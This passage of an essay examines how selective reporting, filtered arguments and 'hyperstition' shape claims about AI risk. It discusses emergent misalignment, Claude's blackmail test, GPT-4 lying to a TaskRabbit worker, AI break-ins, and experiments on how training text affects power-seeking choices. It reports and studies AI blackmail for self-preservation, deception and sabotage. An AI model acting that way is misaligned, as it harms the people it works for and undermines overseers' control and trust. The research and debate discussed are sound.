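Something similar happened with emergent misalignment, the finding that models trained on narrowly bad material, such as insecure code, can give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the rate of such answers was 20% on the best-known questions but only 6% on 48 questions that researchers had chosen in advance. It suggests that selecting striking questions may have made the behavior look more common than it is, but accepts that the original studies demonstrated the phenomenon.

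### Simulated scientists

To study how sharing results affects a scientific community, the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated one in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). His simulated scientists chose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist used whichever method looked better so far and shared the results with some or all of the others. When everyone heard from everyone, a few unlucky early results could lead the whole group to drop the better method, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Groups whose members heard from only a few colleagues took longer to settle on a method but chose the better one more often. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that this advantage appears mainly when the problem is hard, for example when the two methods are nearly equal, so it isn't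 a general reason for AI researchers to talk to one another less.

The scientists in Zollman's model shared all their results. O'Connor, James Weatherall and Bruner, who had tobacco companies in mind, added a propagandist who passes on to policymakers only the genuine results that happen to favor the worse option. The policymakers could then reach the wrong conclusion even when the scientists reached the right one. This selective sharing worked better when studies were small, because small studies are more likely to come out wrong by chance. A shared taste for striking results has much the same effect in the chatbot example, even though nobody there intends to mislead anyone.

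Selection can also change how researchers work. In *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated laboratories that differed in how much effort they put into each study. Careful laboratories made fewer false discoveries but published less. When the laboratories with the most publications trained the next generation, effort fell and false discoveries increased, although nobody cheated. Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it.

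AI safety researchers may face a similar pressure to design tests that produce memorable results. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have "results that are visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. That doesn't make the results false, but if researchers drop test designs that don't produce visceral results, some of the selection happens before anyone writes a report.

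### Which arguments people find

Arguments can be filtered in the same way. People who find the case for extinction risk from AI absurd usually work on something else, while people who find it convincing may spend years improving it. If 20 people work full-time on one side and one person on the other, and each finds one good argument a year, the larger side gains 19 more arguments a year than the smaller one, even if there are equally many good arguments to find on both sides. A newcomer who raises an objection will then meet someone with a ready answer and will probably lose the debate, whether or not the objection is sound. Some forecasters who take AI risk seriously still distrust estimates of 80% or more for this reason.

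Social pressure may add to this. Some people raise their estimates of the danger after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live. They may have heard better arguments there, or they may have just adopted the views of new friends.

One reasonable reply is that a lopsided debate doesn't show that the winning side is wrong. Biologists have compiled answers to every common creationist objection, and the biologists are right. Another is that after decades of argument, new arguments matter less than early ones did, and anyone can examine the known ones directly. Outside the AI safety community, people also mostly face pressure to dismiss the danger, because it sounds like science fiction. Finally, people who think dangerous AI is easy to build may keep their best reasons to themselves to avoid helping anyone build it, which would make the public case for their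 view look weaker than it is.

Selective sharing also affects people who doubt AI risk. Someone whose friends all find the idea silly will hear many polished jokes about it and few of the best arguments for taking it seriously. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that one's own side keeps winning the argument, but it doesn't provide a better estimate of the risk.

### A belief that relieves tension

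In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks why successionism, a belief held on the other side of the debate, might spread whether or not it is true. Successionism is the view that AI will replace humanity and that this would be good, heroic or at least inevitable.

In this explanation, most people who build advanced AI know the basic arguments that it could be dangerous but keep building it, even though nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. The prospect of becoming obsolete is also sad. Ideas that remove these tensions have an advantage. For example, if AIs are humanity's children, their builders are more like proud parents than people taking a terrible risk. Kulveit expects people to assemble such views from existing ideas, including guilt about how humans treat animals, the moral case for widening the circle of concern, and the belief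 that history has a direction.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that someone could write nearly the same essay about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Other readers suggested motives that such an essay could cite. One wondered whether believing that doom is very likely might be the comfortable position, since further bad news then hurts less and one's own failures hardly matter. Another mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy feeling that they know a very important secret. This reader also warned that explaining beliefs by the comfort they bring could discredit almost any belief, including true ones.

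Kulveit partly agreed, saying that several examples would have been better than one and mentioning unpublished notes with similar worries about belief in doom. Kulveit also said that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of its content. If so, such explanations are a poor way to find out who is right, because they would weaken a true view as well.

Kulveit argues that successionism is false and dangerous, separately from explaining how the belief spreads. That explanation is plausible but untested. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development, so a survey could compare people who build AI with equally well-informed people who don't. If successionism is no more common among the builders, the explanation is probably wrong. The comfort theory of doom also needs testing, perhaps by asking people about their estimates and their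 distress at regular intervals.

### The charge that stories of doom are unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack the case for extinction more directly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. Their main target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that present training methods will give AIs alien preferences, and that sufficiently powerful AIs will kill everyone while pursuing those preferences.

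Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody can be expected to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But they say a theory of how training works should also make predictions about weaker systems, and that Yudkowsky and Soares instead fit each new development to their theory afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Claude's blackmail and an antisemitic outburst by the chatbot Grok as signs of alien drives, but Barnett and colleagues reply that both behaviors are distinctly human. They add that if an AI's friendliness is dismissed as evidence because it might be pretending, the same reasoning would let us suspect a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

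Critics have replied in several ways:

- In a forum discussion also titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one participant argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so logical arguments have to count too. When researchers do produce a demonstration, this participant complained, people dismiss it as artificial.
- Another participant wrote that preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous. A selfish human with overwhelming power would be bad enough.
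- The writer S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, points out that no existing model could survive without people or take over. The lack of plots to kill everyone is therefore weak evidence about models that could.

The first and third replies are logically sound, but the more reasons there are why present systems can't reveal the danger, the less those systems can support a confident prediction of it. The replies may allow a 10% estimate without supporting one of 99%.

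The charge also applies to the people who made it. People blackmail, cheat, flatter and kill, so a theory of "human drives" can be made to fit almost any harmful act by an AI. S.K.'s counterexample is GPT-4o's fascination with spirals, which is hard to call typically human. Kulveit's essay quotes an earlier piece by Barnett and colleagues, which says people can only choose between hastening the AI revolution and waiting for others to start it. If governments halted AI for 20 years, a defender of that view could say they had only delayed it. If optimists and pessimists expect the same events right up to the end, those events can't support the optimists either.

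The break-ins by AI models in 2026 show that interpreting evidence afterward helps little. A pessimist can point out that the models did things nobody wanted, while Barnett and colleagues can point out that Anthropic found recklessness in pursuing a task and no goal beyond it, which resembles the cheating they had already listed as a realistic risk. A forecast made in 2025 with a probability attached would have been more useful than either interpretation.

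### How stories about AI get into AI

Claims about AI can also affect the systems they describe, because developers train models on text from the internet. People call a claim that helps make itself true in this way "hyperstition". Anthropic suggested that this had happened with the blackmail test when it wrote on X in May 2026 that it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

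The technical work behind the post is more cautious. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats. Faced with an office full of emails and tools, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They say it "most likely" got its expectations of AI from science fiction. Their evidence includes three findings:

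- In a related sabotage test, the model misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though the safety training had stuck to the name.
- Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail.
- Later training that rewarded harmless behavior made the models better, including one without the added documents. This counts against the theory that such training had caused the problem.

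The second finding shows that stories can reduce blackmail, but it doesn't show that stories about evil AIs caused it. Kutasov and colleagues never removed the evil AIs from the pretraining text to see what would happen. They also got a larger improvement by training on conversations in which Claude advises people about ethical dilemmas, which cut misbehavior across three staged tests from 22% to about 1%.

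*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that the post on X claimed more than the research showed. It suggests that Claude might have copied stories in which humans blackmail one another, or learned a weak drive for power in later training. Defenders answered that the experiments do show that pretraining matters, which makes Anthropic's explanation plausible. One defender still thought that a contrived plot, full of clues that make sense only if somebody commits blackmail, had probably played a big part. There is decent support for the claim that pretraining was largely responsible, but the claim that stories about evil AI were responsible is a guess about which part of pretraining mattered.

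The hedge weakened as the explanation spread. "Most likely" in the technical post became "we believe" on X. The Next Web then wrote that Claude "did what the stories said it would do". It listed Reddit threads and earnest articles about misaligned AI among the sources, though the technical post names science fiction. A reader could easily conclude that researchers who warn about AI had caused the blackmail.

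### Changing what a model reads

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of experiment needed to test Anthropic's explanation. The researchers trained small language models from scratch and changed only the text about AI, with added documents making up about 1% of the training text. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which served the AI's own power or survival. The percentages show how often each model picked that option.

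| Change to the training text | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Removed most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row supports Anthropic's guess, because models that had read little about AI made fewer bad choices. But most of the bad choices remained, so text about AI can't be the whole explanation. The third row is weaker evidence, because the added documents covered situations like those in the article scenarios and made no difference in the textbook ones. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% may reflect the lack of a clear preference more than bad intentions.

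Tice and colleagues then put all the models through the same post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). Afterward, the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The harm from those stories lasted only when they were added near the end of pretraining, while the benefit of stories about well-behaved AI lasted whether or not they were added then.

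*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that lessons a model learns from documents can be fragile. The researchers used 190 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) to teach a model about a fictional shipping business whose dispatchers follow a charter instead of maximizing profit. They then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In another version, 164 of the 8,192 decisions (2%) clearly favored profit, and the model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter when asked.

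This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that good stories kept their effect, because Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behavior, which the stories also encouraged. But if 2% of the examples can undo the effect of what a model has read, strong claims that gloomy articles alone will doom future AI, or that cheerful ones will save it, are probably wrong.

None of this is a good argument for keeping quiet about AI risk. Adding good examples to the training data worked much better than removing text about AI, and developers decide what their models train on. An *Alignment Pretraining* researcher wrote in the discussion of Anthropic's post that the paper didn't advocate self-censorship, but that people on Twitter had mocked it as though it did.

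The loop can in principle sustain itself, because people post what AI tells them and developers train new AI on the posts. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model this mathematically. Let δ be the share of errors that people catch or forget in each round, μ the share of their information that comes from AI, and α how much social sharing multiplies errors. With no filtering of AI content, their equations imply that errors die out if:

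(1 − δ) × (α × (1 − μ) + μ) < 1

If people catch 20% of errors, get 30% of their information from AI, and sharing multiplies errors by 1.2, the left side is 0.8 × (0.84 + 0.3), or about 0.91, and errors slowly fade. If sharing multiplies errors by 1.5, the left side is 1.08, and errors grow. Nobody has measured these quantities for claims about AI, so the equation can show how checking and sharing trade off but can't predict what will happen.

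### What might help

The possible remedies differ greatly in cost, and few have been tried on claims about AI.

| Remedy | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the number of tests and the null results | Low | Sound in theory; unclear how many readers would use them |
| Write a one-sentence accurate summary | Very low | Suggestive |
| Post the correction where the claim appeared | Low, but only if quick | Good for later sharing |
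| Grade the evidence in incident records | Moderate and continuing | Untested |
| Have outsiders repeat the experiment | High | Good in individual cases |
| Record predictions in advance | Low | Untested for disputes about extinction |

The most direct answer to the chatbot problem is to publish denominators, including the number of test designs that researchers tried and abandoned, which they rarely count. The same report should include null results. Tice and colleagues mention that their method did not prevent emergent misalignment, and Kutasov and colleagues report that 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave only cut misbehavior from 22% to 15%. Neither result is likely to spread widely, but publishing them means other teams don't have to repeat the work.

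Researchers are best able to write a one-sentence summary of their work, and it takes only a few minutes. For Anthropic's work it could have been: "Training on principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut blackmail from 65% to 19%; we suspect stories about evil AI helped cause it, but haven't tested that." The study of British health press releases described earlier suggests that reporters often repeat a source's exaggerations, though the blackmail headlines show that they can also ignore an accurate source. In the post on X, however, the company itself stated the finding more confidently than its research did, so whoever wrote the hedge in the research should also approve the post.

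Research on X's Community Notes suggests that a correction attached to the original post works best if it comes quickly. Researchers who see a post make a mistake about their work could reply under it within the hour, instead of publishing a rebuttal on their own site the following week.

Incident records could rate how bad an event was separately from how strong the evidence for it is. The AI Incident Database listed GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker as an incident, and a reader might not guess that researchers had staged it. A simple scale could have separate grades for events that outsiders have confirmed using logs, events that only the company has described, events that rest on one person's account, and constructed tests. Somebody would have to update the grades as evidence arrived, so this would take more work than it seems. Nobody has tested whether readers would pay attention to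 the grades.

Outside replication is the most convincing remedy, but also the most expensive. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, which would cost $40,000 at $2 an hour. Rerunning a scenario with an existing model is much cheaper, and reruns have overturned one of Anthropic's reassuring anecdotes. Replication wasn't enough in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, though, so employers and funders would also have to reward careful work that produces fewer papers.

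In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Seth Baum (2018) surveyed a wider set of strategies for preventing and correcting false claims about superintelligence. Baum values prevention highly because corrections often fail. The suggestions include educating prominent people before they speak, making misinformation damage the speaker's reputation, warning audiences in advance and building expert consensus.

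Baum borrowed most of the evidence from other subjects, especially global warming, where scientists agree far more than AI researchers do about superintelligence. Announcing a consensus that doesn't exist would be selective sharing. Reputational penalties could backfire too, if they discourage researchers from reporting true results that sound strange. They make more sense for checkable statements, such as how many runs a test had, than for opinions about a technology nobody has built yet. Educating prominent people carries less risk, and the spread of the TaskRabbit story suggests it might be worthwhile.

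Predictions are most useful on questions where the two sides expect different things to happen soon. For example, both sides could forecast whether outside investigators will document, by the end of 2028, a model that spent weeks hiding a goal nobody had given it. If pessimists put the chance at 40% and optimists at 2%, a documented case would favor the pessimists by 20 to 1. The absence of one would favor the optimists by only about 1.6 to 1 (0.98 / 0.60), so it would take several such questions to settle much.

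Betting money can make people more careful about the probabilities they state. In the forum discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one participant put the chance of a single AI overpowering everyone else within ten years below 0.001%, and offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or what they supposedly imply. Any such bet has to be on an event that would come before extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings afterward.
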